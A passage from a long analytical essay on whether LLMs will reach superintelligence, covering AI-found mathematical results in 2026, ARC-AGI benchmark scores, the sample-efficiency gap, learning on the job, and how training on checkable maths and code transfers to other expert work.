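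The numbers of points and neighbours both grow exponentially with f, so δ does not shrink as f grows. If g were 1.1 and C were 10, δ would be about 0.04. Any g above 1 disproves the conjecture. In the mathematicians' short version, δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

Several things help explain why nobody had found this. Sawin points out that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number field and let the distance grow. This gives exactly Erdős's old result for every field, so it offers no hint that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and had considered fields of increasing size, but such constructions are hard to reason about and often fail. Few people would have met all four conditions that Bloom considers necessary: spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove something Erdős believed, seeing promise in other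 number fields and knowing the relevant theory well enough to finish.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the mathematicians who studied the proof could have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one, but nobody had a reason to do so. This is almost exactly Swanson's situation, because the relevant facts were in print but the people who knew them were working on other things.

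Noticing that number theory was relevant was not enough for the proof, because the construction has many adjustable parts and fails for most settings. Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought, says it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample, went quickly through a wide range of ideas, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model and gave it a collection of Erdős problems. Gwern's loop draws pairs of facts at random, whereas this model chose which ideas to try and already had half of the pair, the question Erdős had posed. This fits Amodei's 2023 guess that models had the knowledge but lacked some skill better than it fits the idea that they needed something like daydreaming.

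Timothy Gowers suggests a way to judge how impressive such a proof is. Imagine the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" might count as one bit, or somewhat more here because it was so unexpected. Gowers thinks the whole set of hints for this proof would be fairly short, and was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea. A machine might find a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, although Gowers does not say that this happened. Gowers did not expect the relief to last, and predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to explain away as easier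 than people had thought.

### Hundreds of solutions

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, equivalent to a century of continuous work by one agent. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, 2026).

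A month later OpenAI released 372 results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems to its model, so roughly one in eleven produced a result. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the results solve the problem fully and another 27% solve special cases. Within days the company had withdrawn three and repaired 14. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* gives a similar figure for an earlier set, about $2,000 in total to find ten solutions. Even if each of the roughly ten failures per success cost as much as the success, a result would cost thousands of dollars, not millions. These are the costs of a search that starts from a question and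 concentrates on promising approaches.

One of the October results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that certain solutions of an equation, the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line in the middle of a strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a sliver of the strip that narrows along its length. OpenAI's model excluded them from a quarter of the strip in a 199-page paper, which describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. On 20 November, Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the full hypothesis. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the announcement was four pages long and the computer-checkable proof ran to 17 million lines.

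The scale of these discoveries is easier to judge from a list of problems that no AI company chose. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

Counterexamples are, if anything, slightly rarer in AI's mathematical work than in people's. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, they were 78 of 372, or 21%. Many people had thought AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which these figures contradict. Patel said in November that progress had skewed towards them, and *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), written in August, sorts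 AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

The other half of the view has held up better. Roman Sauer, a mathematician whose response appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model used this trick, along with two papers that built on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says could not be further apart. He calls the solutions "deeply creative". Human mathematicians also get many of their best results by moving a technique from one field to another.

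We cannot tell from such a proof how much the model worked out and how much it took from its training text. Wood notes that when a person fails to cite a closely related paper, colleagues assume the person did not know it. They cannot assume that about a model whose training text probably included the paper. This makes it harder to assign credit, but premise 3 requires only that knowledge and reasoning produce something that was in neither literature, and in mathematics they now do so routinely.

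### Questions that nobody posed

People had written down every problem on djbinder's list before any AI solved it, so the list does not rule out the objection in Toby Ord's August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*. Ord sees the automation of proof as one more stage after the automation of arithmetic and algebra. Ord considers asking the right questions and opening new fields to be higher-level work than proof, and finds very little evidence that AI can do either.

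Ord's argument about questions resembles Gwern's arithmetic about pairs. More mathematical statements could fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that worked through them all, proving each true one in a microsecond, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Being able to judge which questions are interesting would not be enough either, because the machine would not have time to look at them all. Good mathematicians somehow find the important questions without generating most of the others.

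Ord also tries to measure how much of a discovery lies in its question. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the eventual theorem except one bit, the answer. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question already contains 199. But this measure leaves out the work needed to find the answer. The answer to the Riemann hypothesis was also one bit, and it took mathematicians from 1859 to 2026 to find it.

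The argument about new fields is stronger. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians began to study spaces with more than three dimensions, curved surfaces with their own geometry, and fractals. Ord says that someone could have explained the key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, yet these fields took another two thousand years to appear. If he is right, the necessary facts were already known, and a scholar who remembered everything written by 300 BC would have had no particular advantage in inventing these fields. It is also not obvious that skill at proving given statements would supply what was missing.

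Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has written at length on LessWrong about what current AI lacks, argues that thinking of a new concept that mathematicians then find interesting is a considerably narrower target than proving something new and non-trivial. He also warns against inferring too much from early successes, because most examples of an ability are not the most powerful ones. A system that has produced some useful new ideas may be far from producing ideas like probability theory or calculus.

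Patel replies to Ord that if AI cannot ask powerful questions or found new fields, it has solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Patel grants that new concepts matter more than most theorems in mathematics, but argues that they matter much less in AI research. This may be enough to support Patel's forecast, which relies on AI research, but it does not show that AI can ask such questions or found new fields. A superintelligence, as defined here, would have to do both as well as the best mathematicians.

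The line between answering a question and asking one is not very sharp, though, because anyone writing a long proof has to guess which intermediate statements are worth proving. In the unit distance work, the model generated a good question that nobody had given it, whether the enormous complexity of certain arrangements might be a source of counterexamples, and concluded that "Number fields deserve a closer look". But this question served a fixed goal against which progress could be checked, and someone who invents a field has no such goal.

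Ord does not claim that AI is unable to do this. There is little evidence either way, partly because nobody has a good test of whether a question is worth asking. Without such a test, developers also have no automatic check they can use to train the skill. Ord adds that AI may come to do it very soon. Three months earlier, Gowers guessed that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories and asking interesting questions. Results since then have not settled the matter, because companies have mostly given their models lists of known problems. On present evidence, premise 3 is true for discoveries that answer an existing question, but it remains undecided for those that begin with a new one.

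### Discoveries outside mathematics

There seems to be no count like djbinder's for biology or chemistry, and the public examples are more modest. One closely follows Swanson's pattern. *Robin* (Ghareeb et al., 2025) describes a group of AI agents that proposed using ripasudil, an eye drug prescribed for glaucoma in Japan, to treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. The agents reasoned that the disease involves retinal cells that fail to clear away debris, and looked for drugs that might help cells clear it. People carried out the laboratory tests, in which the drug had the predicted effect on cultured cells. These tests don't show whether it helps patients.

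Computer security is closer to mathematics because running an attack shows whether it works. In July 2026, Anthropic published two AI-derived results on breaking cryptographic methods. AI has also found many flaws in ordinary software. According to *Q* (2026), an analysis of how much discovery has accelerated, AI accounts for most of this year's increase in reported flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, two programs that much of the internet relies on. For Firefox and Microsoft's products, researchers credited AI with only a small share of the increase. Reports of severe flaws have grown more slowly than reports of minor ones, so a simple count overstates the gain.

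The mathematical results have had little effect outside mathematics so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was astonished by the October results but knew of no direct practical use for any of them. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), however, he expects that people who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some practical.

The difference between fields may owe more to how long it takes to test a combination of facts than to how well models combine them. Swanson published the fish-oil hypothesis in 1986, and the trial appeared three years later. An LLM could have produced the hypothesis in minutes, along with hundreds of others that looked just as plausible, and each would have needed its own trial.

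## Learning new things from little data

Today's models have learned the literature of mathematics and physics well, but a new employee at a hospital or a film studio has to learn how that particular place operates from a few months of experience. Premise 4 is that whatever LLMs still lack, such as the ability to learn from so little experience, either is unnecessary for superintelligence or will come soon.

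### Skill that practice can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what it already knew, how much it practised and how unfamiliar the tasks are. In schematic form, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

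and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts, and only relevant knowledge counts. Experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is higher when the final test differs more from the practice. If two people with the same background become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand, they have the same skill, but the first is more intelligent by this measure.

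On this definition, a good memory can hide low intelligence. Chollet imagines a program with a table that lists a vast number of situations in a video game and a good action for each. The program finds the stored situation most like the current one and copies its action. With enough entries, such a program could play any given video game well, but it could cope with almost nothing else. If a situation had six features with ten possible values each, a million entries would cover every case. With twelve features, it would take a trillion. Developers can therefore increase a program's skill by adding data, wherever they can generate enough of it.

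OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. We can infer that a human champion is good at learning, because people aren't born knowing the game and don't have 45,000 years to practise. This reasoning doesn't apply to programs, including an LLM that passes a law exam after reading millions of pages of law.

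Chollet does not claim that this is the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Superintelligence, as defined at the start, depends on how well a system performs, not how it learned, so a system that learns very inefficiently could in principle qualify. But mastering an unfamiliar job is also a cognitive task, and the best human experts are good at it.

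### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that solvers need few priors and little experience. The puzzles assume only the kind of knowledge he thinks people are born with, such as that objects persist when they move, and each task has its own rule. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps this format but requires several steps of reasoning, and a typical task takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds.

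*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a collection of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover even what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people new to the game, so a program that tries everything scores badly.

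Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. The winner of a 2020 competition got about 20%, and the best entry in 2024 got 53.5%. Since then, scores on the later versions have risen much faster:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Best models | – | under 1% | – |
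| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The December 2025 score comes from ARC Prize (2025), and Mowshowitz quotes the organisation's November 2026 results. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Pickr's *ChatGPT moves to Astra in 6, but is it any smarter?* compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. If those two models used the standard setup, the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that setup, which is still more than twice Claude Opus 5's score.

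### What the scores leave of the sceptical case

Astra did not get lost in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to still distinguish people from AI even after AI could finish the games. When earlier models were failing ARC-AGI-3, Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that "a human is never lost", whereas the models were "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and therefore lost in a game unlike any they had seen.

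In February 2026, Chollet had predicted that models would master the test in about a year, and that scores would rise quickly if large labs aimed at it directly. The ARC-AGI-3 paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, had already said that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence. It added that they reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly, while people's reasoning has no such limits. ARC Prize's announcement of the Astra result, which Chollet reviewed, calls it "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

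Labs may have used Chollet's table on a larger scale. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles like those in ARC, check the solutions, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that models had trained heavily on tasks like those in the first two versions of ARC. Gemini 3, given plain grids of numbers, wrote in its chain of thought that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses these colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

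ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to prevent this by making the games very different from each other. They checked for a single program that could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If one existed, the games were probably too similar. Even so, the score counts only actions in the test game, not any earlier practice on thousands of home-made games. Chollet's formula would include that practice in the denominator.

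People bring practice to these games too. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a reply to claims that AI learns inefficiently, describes a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, spikes or keys. People took over 20 minutes to finish the disguised version, compared with under two minutes for the original. Much of what looks like rapid learning in people is applying what they already know.

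Astra's result therefore refutes the claim that LLMs cannot adapt to an unfamiliar task within a session, at least for small games with fixed rules. Even if Astra had practised on other games, it still had to learn these. An expert quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* objects that the test measures only two parts of human intelligence, fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency. But these are exactly the parts that sceptics thought LLMs lacked. Sceptics now have a stronger case about learning that takes weeks or months than about learning that takes an afternoon.

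### High crystallised intelligence, lower fluid intelligence

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, thinks current LLMs are not yet very smart and compensate with broad knowledge and strong rules of thumb for particular fields. In psychologists' terms, they have high crystallised intelligence and lower fluid intelligence. In people, the two tend to go together, because someone who has mastered many subjects in one lifetime must learn quickly. A model can train for far longer and remember far more than a person can, so its knowledge is much weaker evidence of how well it handles new problems. Greenblatt thinks this leads people to overestimate AI.

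He also distinguishes adapting during a task from learning over a long period, and thinks AI is relatively better at the first. The ARC-AGI-3 games mainly test adaptation during a task.

A reply to Greenblatt argues that models do not have one general level of fluid intelligence. On this account, pretraining gives a model vast factual knowledge and a weak general ability to learn from its context. RLVR then adds stored skills that look like strong fluid intelligence when the model uses them. The ability is real within the topics that RLVR covered, since the model solves new problems there, but on sufficiently unfamiliar topics the model has only the weak ability it got from pretraining. People, by contrast, can often think well about subjects they know little about.

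Another commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that models have predicted the next token trillions of times and completed perhaps ten million short tasks, but training has hardly ever required them to learn something over several days. Greenblatt replied that a person educated entirely through varied eight-hour projects would probably still succeed at a year-long one. The commenter was less sure, having taught philosophy students who had written only short essays and struggled with their first long one.

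If models lack practice on long tasks, then longer training tasks should help. If RLVR produces only local skill, developers have to cover one topic after another, unless models learn to set themselves suitable exercises whenever they meet something new. The chess experiments described earlier fit the idea that skill is local, since GPT-5 played familiar positions well and scattered ones badly, but those experiments predate Astra. Nobody seems to have tested whether a current model can spend months learning a field that its developers had not trained it for.

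### Where the million-fold gap comes from

The usual measure of long-term learning is sample efficiency. In a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, this comes to 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, which is near the top of his range, because a million-fold difference requires a corpus of 200 trillion tokens.

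The answer changes greatly if human experience includes more than words:

| Human experience | Model's training data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens of language by adulthood | 10 trillion tokens | Model gets 50,000 times more |
| 200 million tokens of language by adulthood | 100 trillion tokens | Model gets 500,000 times more |
| 100 billion tokens, including the senses | 100 trillion tokens | Model gets 1,000 times more |
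| 2.4 quadrillion bits from the eyes by age 12 | 160 trillion bits of text | Child gets 15 times more |

The third row uses a figure within Patel's range for sensory data. The last row comes from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which assumes that a million nerve fibres leave each eye, each carrying about ten bits a second. Adding a fifth for the second eye and multiplying by 200 million waking seconds gives 2.4 quadrillion bits. The text figure is for 40 trillion tokens at about four bits each.

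However, sensory data probably does not explain why people learn so efficiently. Patel points out that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and Steven Byrnes says something similar about people who are both. A deaf person who communicates by reading and signing may take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

Another objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store what a model's weights store. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but three billion base pairs at two bits each come to only 750 megabytes. The largest models take up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied a few very useful assumptions, along with drives such as curiosity that direct children towards informative experiences.

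Brains might also learn from less data because they are bigger. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel puts leading models at around five trillion parameters. To see how much size helps, he uses a formula from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, which relates a model's prediction error L to its parameters N and training tokens D:

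$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is error that no model can remove, the second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of having too little data. With a fixed computing budget, the best split between parameters and data makes α times the second term equal to β times the third. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, so the second term is then 0.82 times the third. An infinitely large model would remove the second term altogether. The third could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the total error, and the model would need only

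$$1.82^{-1/0.28} \approx 0.12$$

times as much data. That is a saving of about eight and a half times, close to the factor of ten that Patel gives. If the formula holds that far beyond the models it was fitted to, size alone cannot close a gap of thousands.

But the formula measures how well a model predicts text, and people are worse at that than models were in 2022. A model also learns dozens of languages and most of the world's published science, which no child does. Dividing one total by the other ignores this additional learning, so it exaggerates the difference in efficiency.

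Patel's better evidence is how much teaching an already trained model needs to learn a new skill. He says each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who write example solutions and marking schemes, and a great deal of practice. A programmer does not need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. The model's practice is inefficient partly because a pass-or-fail check supplies at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, puts the information gained from the longest chains of reasoning at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

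It is hard to settle why people learn to drive with so much less practice than AI systems. A teenager needs about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles on public roads. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of this difference to the small computers in cars, which can run only small models, and small models need more data. Tesla's computer, for example, has only 16 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes replies that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* accepts that some ideas are still missing but expects them to resemble current methods. Byrnes expects a different kind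 of algorithm, which is why he rejects premise 4.

### Better data or better learners

If models were becoming better learners, we would expect new designs to explain much of their progress. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested this for pretraining in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with public text collections from the same years. They trained small models on these combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For each design or collection, they calculated how much less computing it took to match the 2019 version.

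The 2025 text collection cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to select the text that improves a model most. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of what people have called algorithmic progress.

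This supports Patel's view that labs have mainly trained similar models on better text, but the experiment has serious limits. If the two gains multiplied, the newest design and the newest text together would need about 44 times less computing than the 2019 pair. The yearly rate that Patel and Han measured for both together implies only about 15 times less, so the split between data and design is uncertain. Their models were also tiny, and small models benefit most from carefully selected text because they have little capacity to spare for junk. Many design improvements are meant to keep very large training runs stable, and tests on small models cannot measure that benefit. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress.

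### A researcher who forgets every day

A language model that relies on notes to remember its work is like a brilliant researcher who remembers everything published before joining a laboratory but nothing that has happened since. Each morning the researcher starts again from yesterday's notes. The notes can record which experiments failed and what a colleague prefers, but they are less useful for what the researcher would normally learn through practice, such as a feel for which results look suspicious. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a follow-up by Patel, describes teaching the saxophone this way, with a student who tries the instrument once, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another student who has never played.

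In one respect, a deployed LLM with fixed weights is more limited than a person with amnesia, because practice does not change its weights. After brain surgery in 1953, the patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events, but over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember having practised.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure the deficit in their 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI*. They compared models with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities drawn from research on human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this perhaps the most important bottleneck, and warn that very long contexts can disguise the problem without solving it. A system with no lasting memory could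 still score 90%, so the total understates how much the gap would matter in a job that takes months to learn.

The two ARC-AGI-3 setups give a rough idea of how well notes replace memory. On equally difficult games, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% when it carried forward only its own notes and 98.6% when its earlier reasoning was preserved as well. Notes were evidently a poor substitute for memory, even within a single game. The higher score is encouraging for long contexts, though most of these games take a person only minutes.

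### Can labs do without it?

Developers' most practical answer to this is that a model is trained once and may then work in billions of sessions. If teaching a model a skill costs $100 million and people use that skill a billion times, the training adds ten cents to the cost of each use. Patel accepts this argument for common tasks, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that models could automate many jobs quickly even if they always needed 100 times more data than people. But if the same $100 million were spent on learning one company's habits for use in a thousand sessions, it would add $100,000 to each. Sharing the cost works for knowledge that many users need, but much of what employees learn on the job is useful only to their employer.

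Some people think a trained model can learn new things from little data within a session. *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts Patel's figure but considers training "the wrong loop" to measure. Models learn quickly from their context, and often need only one example to pick up an unfamiliar notation. Optimists therefore propose fitting an employee's first six months of experience into the context window.

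Storage is one difficulty, though Patel doubts that it is the main one. He notes that Llama 3 70B uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. At 2,000 words an hour, six months of office work comes to about two million words, which would need 640 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the model. Video uses about a million tokens an hour, so six months of it would need 320 terabytes. Newer designs store much less per token. Patel thinks the more basic problem is that keeping a complete record differs from how people learn. They extract a few lessons from their work, and this compression helps them to apply what they learned elsewhere.

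Labs would therefore like to move lessons from the context into the weights. Patel describes one method, called on-policy self-distillation. Suppose an AI assistant discovers during a week's work that a finance team rejects any invoice without an order number. A copy that still has the week in its context acts as the teacher, and a copy without it acts as the student. The student attempts similar tasks, and training adjusts its weights so that its predictions at each token come closer to the teacher's. Eventually the student adds the order number without being told. This method needs no automatic check on the final result, and it gives the student feedback on every token instead of a single score at the end.

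It depends on the teacher having learned the right lesson, and a week with one user provides little data. According to Patel, companies have so far made online learning work only where a model learns the same thing from an enormous number of users. The code editor Cursor, for example, updates its suggestion model from more than 400 million requests a day.

More speculatively, a model could build a simulation of its work and practise in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, did this by learning to predict how a game responds and then planning with its predictions. Its successor beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play. It failed badly at games that require long exploration, scoring 100 points on Private Eye against about 70,000 for a person. Byrnes objects that simulated practice should count as practice too, so the scores do not show that the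 program learns as efficiently as a person. That may not matter to a company with little real data and plenty of computing power, but an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

In a reply to Patel, Nathan Lambert says he thinks the field should worry less about sample efficiency. He compares this preoccupation to the bad career strategy of working on your weaknesses instead of making the most of your strengths. He says the human brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but matching it might take $100 trillion of research, while existing methods are already certain to transform a great deal of work. This is good advice for a company, but it does less to support premise 4, since Lambert does not expect those methods to lead to general superintelligence. Patel replied that studying the differences between people and AI shows what AGI would still require.

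Superintelligence at "virtually all cognitive tasks" seems to require some form of lasting learning, because too many jobs depend on knowledge that nobody can collect in advance. It is less clear whether such learning will come soon. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In a later essay, he describes how models might be learning from each week's work by the end of 2027. Several plausible methods exist, but none has yet been shown to work across ordinary jobs. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it matches human fluid intelligence, and thinks the automated researchers would probably then find a way to reach that level.

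If one of these methods works, the effects could be large and sudden. Copies of a model could learn in thousands of different workplaces and combine what each had learned, whereas a person cannot copy a skill into anyone else. Patel has suggested that such a system might in effect become a superintelligence without any further improvement in its algorithms. Greenblatt thinks this is reasonable, but adds that it might happen more slowly if such efficient learning takes a lot of computing power.

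## From problems with checkable answers to other expert work

Most of AI's superhuman results so far come from mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically. Premise 5 is that this success carries over to the rest of expert work. It would do so most directly if the skills themselves transferred, so that a model that learned to plan a long proof and catch its own errors also got better at planning an advertising campaign. Developers could then keep training on maths and code and get the other abilities with little extra training. Otherwise they would have to train on each kind of work separately, and much of it is hard to train on.

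### Checking an answer and trying again

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why models have been so slow to learn computer use (operating ordinary programs and websites by clicking and typing). The results are easy to check, such as whether a shopping agent ordered the right item. He argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it many times in parallel from the same starting point. To teach programming, a developer can copy a software project a thousand times and have a thousand agents try to add the same missing feature. But a thousand agents cannot try the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block the bots.

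Identical starting points matter because RLVR trains a model by comparing its attempts at the same problem. If the situation changes between attempts, a better score may come from that change rather than from anything the model did.

Developers can build imitations of popular websites for agents to practise on, but Patel says this still takes a lot of labour. He also mentions that models see little good visual data in pretraining, and that video quickly fills the context window. He expected computer use to improve greatly once AI could build the imitations itself. Models have since become much better at it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 89.3% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, apparently with credit for partly finished work. Complete success on long tasks is less common. Snorkel AI's benchmark page, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, lists a best score of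 44.3% on the 108 long workflows of OSWorld 2.0, by the older Claude Opus 5.

Nobody can build a faithful imitation of an election or a new company so easily. Each attempt takes months or years, changes the conditions for the next one, and ends in a single result with many possible causes. Four jobs show how the two properties can come apart:

| Job | Can a machine check the result? | Can a model practise it cheaply? |
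|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes, if the proof is in a formal language | Yes |
| Fixing a program | Mostly, by running tests | Yes, on identical copies |
| Editing a video | Only simple things, such as its length | Yes, but someone has to judge each version |
| Running a clinical trial | Partly, after the trial ends | No, each attempt takes patients and often years |

Even programming is less checkable than it looks. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that pass the automatic tests. A clinical trial can give a clear answer about a drug, but a drug's failure doesn't show that the team ran the trial badly. Better automatic judges would therefore help a model learn video editing but do little to speed up its practice at running clinical trials.

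### What maths training does for other skills

The direct way to measure transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, and found that most of those that did well in maths had not improved correspondingly elsewhere. The training method seemed to matter most. They then trained copies of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on the same maths problems, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating a stronger model's solutions, and measured transfer as

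$$\text{TI} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{maths}}} \times 100$$

where ΔR is the average proportional improvement over the original model on a group of tests. On everyday tasks such as conversation and following instructions, reinforcement learning gave an index of +29, so those scores rose about 29% as much, in proportion, as the maths scores. Imitation gave −41 at best, which means that it made the model worse at them.

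Even with reinforcement learning, the gains were uneven. The average maths score rose from 27.7% to 53.8%, a programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%, and a planning score from 10.7% to 65.4%. But scores rose by less than three points on medical questions and less than one point on instruction-following. The original model had only been pretrained, so some of the large gains may come from learning to give answers in a usable form.

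In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) included open-ended conversation, which has no correct answers. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 maths problems, checking its answers automatically. They trained another copy on 5,000 conversational prompts, scoring its replies with a reward model, a separate network that had learned from human preferences.

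| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths, automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on maths improved the model's conversation, but training on conversation improved it twice as much. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from a range of subjects, still scored only 30.3%, so adding more of them did not close the gap. More surprisingly, the copy trained on conversation became nearly as good at maths as the copy trained on maths, without ever seeing a correct answer. Perhaps pretraining had already supplied much of the ability, and either reward was enough to bring it out.

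A reward model can therefore sometimes replace an automatic check, which makes it less important whether maths skills transfer to other work on their own. But another language model judged the conversations, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model. Answering a chat prompt is also a much smaller task than most professional work.

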